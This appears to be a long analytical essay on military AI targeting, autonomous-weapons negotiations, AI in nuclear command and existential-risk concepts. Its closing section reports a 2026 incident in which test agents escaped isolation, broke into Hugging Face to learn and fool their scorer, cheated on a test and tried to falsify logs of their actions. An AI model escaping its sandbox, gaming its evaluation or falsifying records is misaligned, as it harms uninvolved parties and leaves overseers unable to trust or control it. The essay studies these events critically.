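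Israel has confirmed that it uses one such system, Habsora, or "the Gospel", which mostly proposes buildings and other sites as targets. In November 2023 the Israeli army wrote on its website that the system uses AI to recommend targets rapidly to an analyst, and that each recommendation is meant to match the analyst's own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said earlier that year that intelligence officers used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while an AI system used in the 2021 war produced 100 in a day. The journalist Yuval Abraham, writing in +972 Magazine and Local Call that November, quoted a former intelligence officer who called the result a "mass assassination factory" that valued quantity over quality. The army and its critics agree that the Gospel produces targets much faster than people did, but disagree about how well anybody checks them.

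Lavender is more disputed. In April 2024 Abraham reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the system scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had flagged as many as 37,000 of them. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90 per cent were correct, and then allowed staff to adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said the army permitted a strike on one junior militant even when it expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

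The Israeli army denied most of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. But Abraham also cited a 2023 lecture in which a commander from Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence corps, described using machine learning to find members of armed groups, which is hard to reconcile with the first part of the denial. The claims about 20-second reviews and permitted civilian deaths depend on anonymous officers who had direct knowledge, but outsiders cannot check their accounts against records. A written rule requiring independent review does not disprove those accounts, because the officers complained that people did not review targets properly in practice.

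Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to analyse drone video. Palantir makes the current version, the Maven Smart System, which NATO also uses. An American official told Bloomberg in 2024 that it had helped to find targets for air strikes in the Middle East that February, and that people checked its proposals. Klare writes that US forces used it to help identify targets in Iran during the US-Israeli strikes of February to April 2026. He does not report how many targets Maven proposed, how many of its proposals officers rejected, or whether any of them led to a mistaken strike. Outsiders therefore know that such a system has been used in a major air campaign, but they know very little about how well people reviewed its proposals.

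### Speed and deference

Human review can fail because reviewers have too little time. If the officers' figures for Lavender are right, reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours, or more than 18 years for one analyst working full time. A 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list and the error rate came from a sample. A reviewer who checked only whether the person was a man could not find many of those mistakes.

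American targeting staff have also set themselves a fast pace. In 2024, Emelia Probasco of CSET described how a US Army corps used Maven in exercises to do the work of some 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20. The corps aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If all 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. This was a goal for exercises, and 72 seconds may be roughly enough for a tank in an open field, but a decision about a house with a family in it needs much longer.

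Reviewers can also fail because they defer to the machine, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed a flight-simulation task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to warn of problems, students who had it missed more of them than those without it. They also often followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of AI or human advice. Over-reliance on AI was most common among people who knew a little about it, while those who knew least tended to distrust it and those who knew most were better balanced. Neither experiment tested officers choosing real targets, but together they suggest that training helps and that putting a person between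 the software and the weapon isn't enough.

In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an enemy missile, and the human who made the final decision largely repeated its error. The British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

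Human targeting without such software also makes deadly mistakes. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after people watching a car for hours wrongly concluded that its driver was a terrorist. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) claims that military AI will reduce unintentional harm by giving commanders a clearer picture of the situation. It could do so if armies used the time it saves to check each target more carefully. The accounts from Gaza and the goal set for Maven suggest that armies tend to use that time to attack more targets, as participants in the Geneva exchanges feared. An army could show otherwise by publishing how long its reviewers spend on each proposed target and how many they reject.

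From December 2027, Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In most cases, police will also need two competent people to separately verify a match from remote face-recognition software before acting on it. The Act will not require this check of an army that uses the same software to decide whom to attack.

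## Autonomous weapons and human control

An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target proposed by software still decides whether to attack it. With an autonomous weapon, nobody makes that decision about the particular target, because the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once activated.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does, so it need not look like a robot. Anews points out that not all military drones are autonomous, and not all autonomous weapons use AI. A remotely operated drone is not autonomous, because its pilot, who may be on another continent, chooses the target and fires. A ship's gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself is autonomous once a sailor switches it on, and navies have had such guns since around 1980.

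The parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) argued for more than a decade over how to define lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). A December 2025 draft from their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), *Rolling text* (2025), covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system counts even if a person set the target's characteristics beforehand, or if an army uses it only to destroy objects.

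Loitering munitions are a borderline case. They are small aircraft with warheads that circle over an area until they dive into a target. Some models send video to an operator, who picks out a vehicle and orders the dive, which makes them much like remotely piloted drones. The Israeli-made Harpy searches for radar transmitters and dives into one without an operator's approval. Other models can work either way.

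Shortly before adoption in September 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, put on record how the group understood its final definition. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. A munition with an autonomous mode therefore seems to meet the definition even if its maker sells it mainly for manual use.

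He also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group. If soldiers set a munition to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the munition determines which objects to hit, so it is an autonomous weapon. If they send it against a particular column of tanks they have spotted, they have determined the group themselves, and this use apparently falls outside the definition even if software picks the tank. The distinction is sensible but hard to check after a strike, because the wreckage would look the same either way and only the army's own records would show what the soldiers had ordered.

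### Human control and the law of war

Human control is the requirement that people can foresee, limit and answer for a weapon's effects. It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, since that would rule out autonomous weapons. Its main purpose is to ensure someone can carry out the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution that the law of war places on people.

Suppose a commander sends loitering munitions to find and attack tanks in a district over six hours. Their software recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. If the district contains 40 tanks and 4,000 civilian vehicles, the software will mark 38 tanks and 40 civilian vehicles as targets. In a front-line valley with 40 tanks and 100 civilian vehicles, it will mark 38 tanks and one civilian vehicle. Using the munitions in the district would almost certainly violate the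 duty of distinction, while using them in the valley might be lawful. The commander therefore can't judge whether an attack is lawful from the software's accuracy alone. She also has to know how many tanks and civilian vehicles are in the area, and keep the munitions inside it.

Proportionality is harder to build into a weapon. A tank beside a school may be a lawful target at midnight but not at noon. Whether an attack is proportionate also depends on how much destroying the tank would help the commander's plan, which no sensor on the munition can detect. The duty of precaution includes calling off an attack when circumstances change. If a tank crew tries to surrender in the fifth hour of the mission, somebody must be able to notice and stop the munition, or the commander must have limited the mission to a time and place where such a change was unlikely.

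The December 2025 draft turned these duties into practical measures. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also make sure that people can deactivate the system in time, and that it can't significantly change its own mission settings, for example by learning during the operation. In the example above, the commander might cut the duration from six hours to 20 minutes and the area from the district to the valley.

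Almost every government accepts human control in principle, partly because the term can be interpreted in so many ways. Italy's delegate said that people can exercise it directly or indirectly. Türkiye said on the record that it does not mean constant direct control at every phase, and Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control. A government could satisfy some of these versions by having an officer approve a mission plan hours before the weapon finds a target.

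### The Red Cross's proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. It would prohibit those whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people directly, and it would restrict all others.

The ban on autonomous weapons that target people doesn't depend on how well the software performs. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapon would have to tell fighters from civilians and recognise soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC adds that criminals and armed groups might acquire these weapons, and so might police forces, even though human-rights law allows lethal force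 only as a last resort.

Its proposed wording would ban systems triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, almost the same words used in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. A mine is a crude version of such a system because it injures or kills whoever sets it off while the soldier who laid it is elsewhere.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become targets through their use. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it carries troops, but the bus may be back on its normal route when the munition reaches it. A tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object in the meantime. Under this rule, armies could still kill soldiers with autonomous weapons, since tanks have crews, but it would exclude most situations in which a machine is likely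 to mistake a civilian for a target.

### The argument that existing law suffices

Russia sees no need for new rules. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that he had heard no convincing argument for new prohibitions. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful. India worried that new rules might stigmatise emerging technologies or impede legitimate research, and asked other governments to bear in mind countries' different security situations. Türkiye went further during the expert talks and opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

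The American position is less absolute. The US and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. But the American delegate told the September meeting that states still needed to spell out how existing law applies to these weapons, and suggested that they voluntarily exchange information about their practice. So the US agrees with the ICRC that the application of existing law needs clarifying, but they disagree about whether the result should be binding.

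Existing law covers the clearest cases, since it prohibits any weapon that its users cannot direct at a military target. It doesn't specify how long a munition may search, how large an area it may cover or how often it may be wrong, so each army sets these limits itself, usually in secret. Supporters of new rules also see a gap in accountability, as In den Bosch noted in remarks reported by ThePrint, because the law places duties on states and individuals but not on machines. If a munition destroys a bus full of civilians, prosecutors generally need to show that somebody acted intentionally or recklessly, and a commander who reasonably trusted the weapon's test results may have done neither.

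The convention's history also counts against the Russian argument. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, although general law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They evidently thought a specific ban would add something.

Autonomous weapons may reduce harm, as Russia claims, for instance because a machine would not fire out of fear. The ICRC's restrictions would still allow these weapons against tanks and radars, so the claim matters mainly for the ban on targeting people. The Russian delegate offered no evidence that a machine can recognise someone who is surrendering.

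### How consensus works

A single objection can stop a text in the CCW, but a government seldom has to block one at the end because drafters remove whatever they expect it to reject. The 2021 review conference ended much as the 2026 one would. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* describes how the parties sent the question back to the experts after resistance from Russia, the US and others.

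Consensus keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, an advantage that Japan and South Korea both stressed in September. A treaty that only Austria, Mexico and New Zealand obeyed would do little to protect civilians in Ukraine or Sudan.

The UN General Assembly can decide by vote, and its members have used this to show how isolated the opponents are. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that 166 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and three opposed it. The resolution set up consultations but did not start treaty negotiations, because a few states, notably the US, strongly opposed them. In December 2025 the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The US, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi voted against. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee that went further and called for states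 to negotiate an instrument.

### The experts' text of September 2026

By then the CCW's experts had finished their own text, which they adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. (Some accounts give 5 September, because the meeting ran past midnight after the chair proposed stopping the official clock.) The non-binding text defines autonomous weapons, confirms that humanitarian law applies to them, requires control and human judgement, and lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

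The text was stronger a few days earlier. In den Bosch presented a revised draft on 3 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed a much-disputed paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing among other things. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Switzerland called the revised draft a minimum basis for further work and urged the others not to dilute it.

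The text was diluted the next day, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) attributes the changes to certain states, including Russia and the US. The final version omits design and development, ethical considerations, and all international law other than humanitarian law. It also omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which the ICRC had listed as essential in August because they give practical effect to the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

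Reliability and explainability are also standard items on civilian lists of what makes AI trustworthy, but governments that want these qualities in software for welfare claims could not agree to mention them for weapons. The final text does require that people can understand the effects of an autonomous weapon in different circumstances. This requirement is useful but weaker, because a weapon that often hits the wrong target could still meet it if the commander understands that it does so.

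Governments that disliked the cuts still thought the text was good enough to negotiate from. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but that the text should now become the basis for negotiations because another round of discussion would settle nothing. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

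### The Review Conference of November 2026

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, launch negotiations on binding rules. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the parties settled on "develop" instead. The experts' two-year mandate covers how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 they are to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or something weaker.

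Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. She acknowledged that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" and of private discussions that excluded civil society and observers. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. In Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer complains that technology is moving faster than diplomacy.

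Nakamitsu is right that the new mandate goes further than the previous one, which called only for "elements" of an instrument and did not require the experts to recommend a legal form. But the new mandate is closer to what the US requested than to what Austria wanted. In September the American delegate had asked for several more years, more meetings and further work on how humanitarian law applies. The convention also still requires consensus, so Russia or the US can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

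Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate through the General Assembly, or among themselves, as governments did for the 1997 landmine treaty, which neither Russia nor the US has joined. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them elsewhere, saying competing forums would deepen the divisions. Two more years of talks postpone the choice between a stronger text without the main military powers and a weaker one that might include them.

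### A present reality and an existential danger

Both sides of the dispute over priorities can cite autonomous weapons in support of their case. Four days before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) issued a statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots. In it, Amnesty's Carolyn Horn says that these weapons are "no longer a hypothetical future threat", while Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warns of the "existential dangers" they pose. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute is best known for warning about human extinction, criticised the outcome because "these weapons enable atrocities". The joint appeal that Guterres and the ICRC's president made in August 2026 mentions both people already suffering in conflicts and those who will inherit the world.

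The claim about the present has good but incomplete support. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told reporters in August 2026 that armies already use autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Both statements can be true, since a munition that homes in on a radar is autonomous but doesn't target people. Outsiders rarely learn how involved a human was in a particular strike, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that there hasn't been one.

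Campaigners usually give too little argument for the claim that autonomous weapons pose an existential danger. A munition that hunts tanks can kill civilians but cannot end humanity. If autonomous weapons contribute to extinction, they will probably do so indirectly. Governments may go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers are at risk, or rival systems may escalate a clash before leaders understand it. A future AI system that escaped human control would also be more dangerous if armies had already connected it to weapons. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution mentions miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, but as threats to stability, not to human survival. Texas Public Radio reports that Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups framed the issue as an existential debate and urged action before the weapons became too common to regulate easily. The difficulty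 of regulating them later is a good reason to act quickly, whether or not they threaten human survival.

Both groups can support the same treaty, but people worried about civilians today would most want the ban on targeting people, while those worried about losing control of AI might value the rule that a weapon must not change its own mission settings. The experts' final text includes no ban on targeting people, and in September a delegate listed limits on a system's changes to its mission settings among the missing elements.

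### AI in nuclear command

Present military choices bear much more directly on human survival when they involve nuclear weapons. A full-scale nuclear war could kill billions of people through blast, radiation and famine, although researchers disagree about whether it could kill everyone. Nuclear command, control and communications are the people and equipment that detect an attack, warn a country's leaders and carry their orders to its forces. AI could affect a decision to launch without making it, for example by searching satellite data for signs of incoming missiles or comparing options for a president who has only minutes to choose.

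In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He was right, as sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

Better software could make such alarms rarer and still increase the danger. Suppose a warning system raises a serious false alarm once every ten years, and officers catch 99 out of 100. A false alarm then gets past them about once in 1,000 years. Suppose AI then halves the number of false alarms, but officers come to trust the system so much that they catch only 90 out of 100. A false alarm now gets past them about once in 200 years, five times as often. If the officers stayed as sceptical as before, the same software would halve the risk. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the nuclear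 forces knows the real ones, but they show why a rule that only requires a human somewhere in the process may not be enough.

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations reports that the Assembly demanded that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: France, North Korea, Russia, the UK, the US and Israel, which does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against it. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not.

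Governments could vote against the resolution and still support human control. In 2022 France, the UK and the US promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them. The resolution applies to the whole command system, not only to that decision, and its reference to eliminating nuclear weapons may also have put off governments that intend to keep theirs. Like the Assembly's other resolutions on AI, it is only a recommendation, despite the word "demanded". The agreement between Biden and Xi is not a treaty, and it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it leaves both countries free to let AI prepare the warning on which a president would act.

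## Existential risk, catastrophic risk and present-day harm

A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be the deadliest event in history, but under the definition most researchers start from, it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never recover.

### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and classes existential risks as global and terminal. Car theft is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one.

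Bostrom's category of global risks that humanity could endure roughly matches what policymakers call catastrophic risks, meaning very large harms from which humanity could still recover, though his category also includes worldwide recessions. His more severe examples are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade. He adds that calling a risk endurable doesn't make it acceptable.

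Many people use "existential" to mean only extinction, which leaves out catastrophes that humanity survives but never recovers from. Breakthrough Journal, an American magazine about technology and the environment, does this when it complains that the AI safety debate neglects plausible catastrophes. It cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because too few usable warheads exist, though hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. Nuclear war could still be existential on Bostrom's definition, since the survivors might never rebuild. Defining the term as extinction alone is also too broad. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anybody does, so only premature extinction can count.

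The word "permanently" is the hardest part of the definition to apply. Suppose a disaster killed 99 per cent of 8 billion people, leaving 80 million. It would be catastrophic if their descendants rebuilt a flourishing civilisation after 1,000 years, and existential if they never did. Nobody living in the first century afterwards could tell which had happened, so classifying the disaster would mean forecasting whether civilisation would recover.

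Bostrom also treats risk as depending on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who ordered it had to act on the knowledge they had. Human extinction caused by AI can therefore be speculative and still be an existential risk in his sense, though the risk may be very small.

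*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that genocide can never be existential under this scheme, since it destroys a people and not humanity. This is accurate, and Bostrom gives grounds for the objection when he writes that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst past disasters are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Classifying risks by scale doesn't have to mean ranking duties, but "existential" sounds like "most important", and an official who takes it that way accepts a ranking without an argument for it.

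### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Researchers have often described the dispute over priorities as one between near-term and long-term issues. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers used these labels for at least four different things: which technology causes the harm, when the harm comes, how certain it is and how extreme it is. One paper they examined combined two of these, defining near-term issues by timing (those society is already grappling with) and long-term issues mainly by technology (those that arise when AI is much more advanced).

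The answers often diverge, as these examples show:

| Example | Technology | When the harm comes | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrongly flags welfare claimants for fraud | Current | Now | High | Serious for each claimant, limited in scale |
| Governments use face recognition to build a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can overthrow | Current | Over decades | Low | Existential |
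| Officers trust a false alarm from AI and start a nuclear war | Current | Possibly tomorrow | Low | Catastrophic, perhaps existential |
| An AI far more capable than people escapes their control | Much more advanced | Unknown | Disputed | Existential |

The two middle examples fit neither label. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such cases, especially the lasting effects of current systems, such as inequality that becomes irreversible.

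Mixing the dimensions also makes people talk past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But, as two other researchers replied, Bostrom's argument never assumed that it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, addressed that disagreement more directly when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, arguing that nobody can do productive work on a problem so poorly understood. His objection is about certainty, so it weakens as researchers gather evidence, even if the worst outcome remains decades away.

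### One decisive event or many smaller harms

People on both sides have mostly treated existential and social risks as separate subjects. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had just left Google to warn about it, told CNN that computer scientist Timnit Gebru's ethical concerns were not "existentially serious" in the way his own were. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that harms of the kind Gebru studies could add up to an existential catastrophe.

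In the usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, an extremely capable AI pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival, leading to an abrupt event that kills everyone or ends humanity's prospects. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as by its nature "the decisive moment of human history". Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

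Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how parts of a complex system affect one another, to explain how this might happen. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connections, grows as other parts react to it, and pushes the whole system past a threshold. In her example, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Convincing fakes make public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices and power grids, and governments watch everyone. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, a government that nobody believes will struggle to organise a response to mass unemployment or a blackout.

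Bostrom had already described a form of gradual ruin in his category of "whimpers", in which a civilisation slowly loses what people value, but he reserved it for a far-future civilisation that had moved beyond present-day humanity. Kasirzadeh adds a route to catastrophe that begins with ordinary, present-day harms.

Her scenario is a thought experiment, and she leaves open where the thresholds lie. She allows for partial recoveries but assumes that society grows more fragile overall, and this assumption most needs evidence. Societies also learn from disruption, as banks and regulators sometimes do after a crash. She also needs to show that the collapse would be permanent, which is much harder than showing that it would be terrible. Still, the hypothesis gives someone who cares only about existential risk a reason to take fraud, surveillance and job losses seriously, since a government that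 waited for signs of a superintelligent machine might miss the danger.

### From a recommendation algorithm to a pandemic

Present AI could also make other existential dangers worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's term "risk factor" for something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

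Rivalry over AI can raise tension between nuclear-armed states and lead developers to neglect safety. AI can help attackers break into computer systems, and it might one day help design a pathogen. Surveillance gives governments more power over citizens, and the algorithms that choose what people see online can spread falsehoods and polarise voters, which makes it harder to agree on a response to any danger. The argument that AI worsens climate change is less convincing where it concerns AI's own energy use, because the whole technology industry produced only about 3 to 3.6 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2020.

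Their pandemic example can be followed step by step:

1. Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention.
2. The AI promotes alarming falsehoods about vaccines, because people react to them.
3. Some readers stop trusting health authorities and refuse vaccines or masks.
4. A new and deadlier virus therefore infects more people.
5. So many die that humanity never recovers.

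The first step is ordinary business practice, and the Covid-19 pandemic provides some support for the second and third. False claims about vaccines spread widely on social media, although that doesn't show how many people refused a vaccine because an algorithm had promoted a post. The fourth step is plausible if enough people refuse a vaccine.

The last step in the chain is the weakest. With public cooperation, a virus that kills a tenth of the people it infects might reach 20 per cent of 8 billion people and kill 160 million. If it reached 40 per cent because the public didn't cooperate, it would kill another 160 million, but more than 7.6 billion people would still be alive. A far deadlier virus might threaten human survival, but it would also give people much stronger reasons to ignore the falsehoods and stay at home. The chain is therefore a good argument that present AI raises catastrophic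 risk, but a weak argument that it raises existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their account as a hypothesis and do not estimate how likely any of the chains are.

### Classifying risks by cause

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI that grew out of the Bletchley Park summit, avoids the near-term and long-term labels in its headings. It sorts risks into three classes according to how they arise:

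- Malicious use covers AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
- Malfunctions cover reliability problems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

Each risk class in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes harms of different scales. Malicious use covers both a fraudster's fake voice message and a biological weapon, and malfunctions cover both a chatbot's factual mistake and an AI that nobody can stop. Grouping risks this way helps officials choose remedies, because preventing misuse requires different measures from preventing malfunctions, but it doesn't help them decide what to deal with first. The classes also differ from the law's. A pandemic that a terrorist started with a model's help could be a "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act, whereas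 the report would put it under malicious use. None of the report's risk headings names discrimination or military AI.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, rates the evidence for a risk separately from its severity, a distinction the three classes lack. For crime and misuse, it finds both strong evidence, especially of cyberattacks and fraud, and substantial actual harm. Separate ratings would be more useful than they are here for a risk that could be very severe but has little evidence behind it, because a single score would hide the difference.

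### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran many copies as agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and meant to keep most of them isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents found ways around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

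Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and admitted it the next day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and 700 joined the attack.

The damage was limited. The agents took some private data, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports no effect on its own customers' data or services. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models, and the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets.

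OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour, to investigate why the agents joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents had already found a way to cheat on the test but feared that the automatic scorer would notice. Most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions, though Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their effort was pointless because the version of the scorer that OpenAI used did not check for this kind of cheating.

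METR and Redwood took no payment and had about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI limited their review to the agents' behaviour during one week. They did not examine how effective the company's safeguards were, how far the intrusion went or whether the repairs would work, so the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's own account of those questions.

### A warning or bad engineering

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats it as documented evidence that loss of control is occurring in practice. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went further, writing that compared with earlier cases of cheating by AI, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover (quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*). There is no scale for measuring progress toward a takeover, so her remark is best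 read as an expert's alarm at how far the agents' cooperation and ambition had grown.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, disputes this account. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she says that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Breakthrough Journal also argues that the agents did not act from independent will. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then gave the agents seemingly impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured environment, with its usual safeguards switched off.

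The record gives this reading a lot of support. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue. It also reports OpenAI's finding that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. That is the company's own test, but it suggests that the safeguards missing in July would have made a large difference.

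The two readings conflict less than their supporters suggest. Poor security explains why the agents could get out, but not why hundreds of them attacked another company that had nothing to do with their task. OpenAI's own report concludes that alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend) failed as much as security did. Attributing the behavior to training is not reassuring by itself, because if rewards taught the agents to cheat without anyone intending it, developers may teach a more capable system something worse in the same way. Khlaaf is right that people are responsible, and they would still be responsible if the danger were existential.

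A better test is whether such incidents continue once companies have secured their systems properly. The Nation reports that Anthropic had disclosed four similar hacks by its agents and Meta one, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI. These cases could show that such agents are hard to control or that several companies test them carelessly. The number of incidents alone isn't enough to tell which.

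### Where the incident fits

The break-in was local and endurable on Bostrom's grid, and far from catastrophic. It was near-term on all four of Prunkl and Whittlestone's measures, because the technology already existed and the harm was immediate, well documented and small. Yet it involved loss of control, which had been the standard example of a long-term concern. After July 2026 it makes little sense to treat loss of control as a problem only for hypothetical machines, or to assume that anyone who studies it is neglecting present-day harm.

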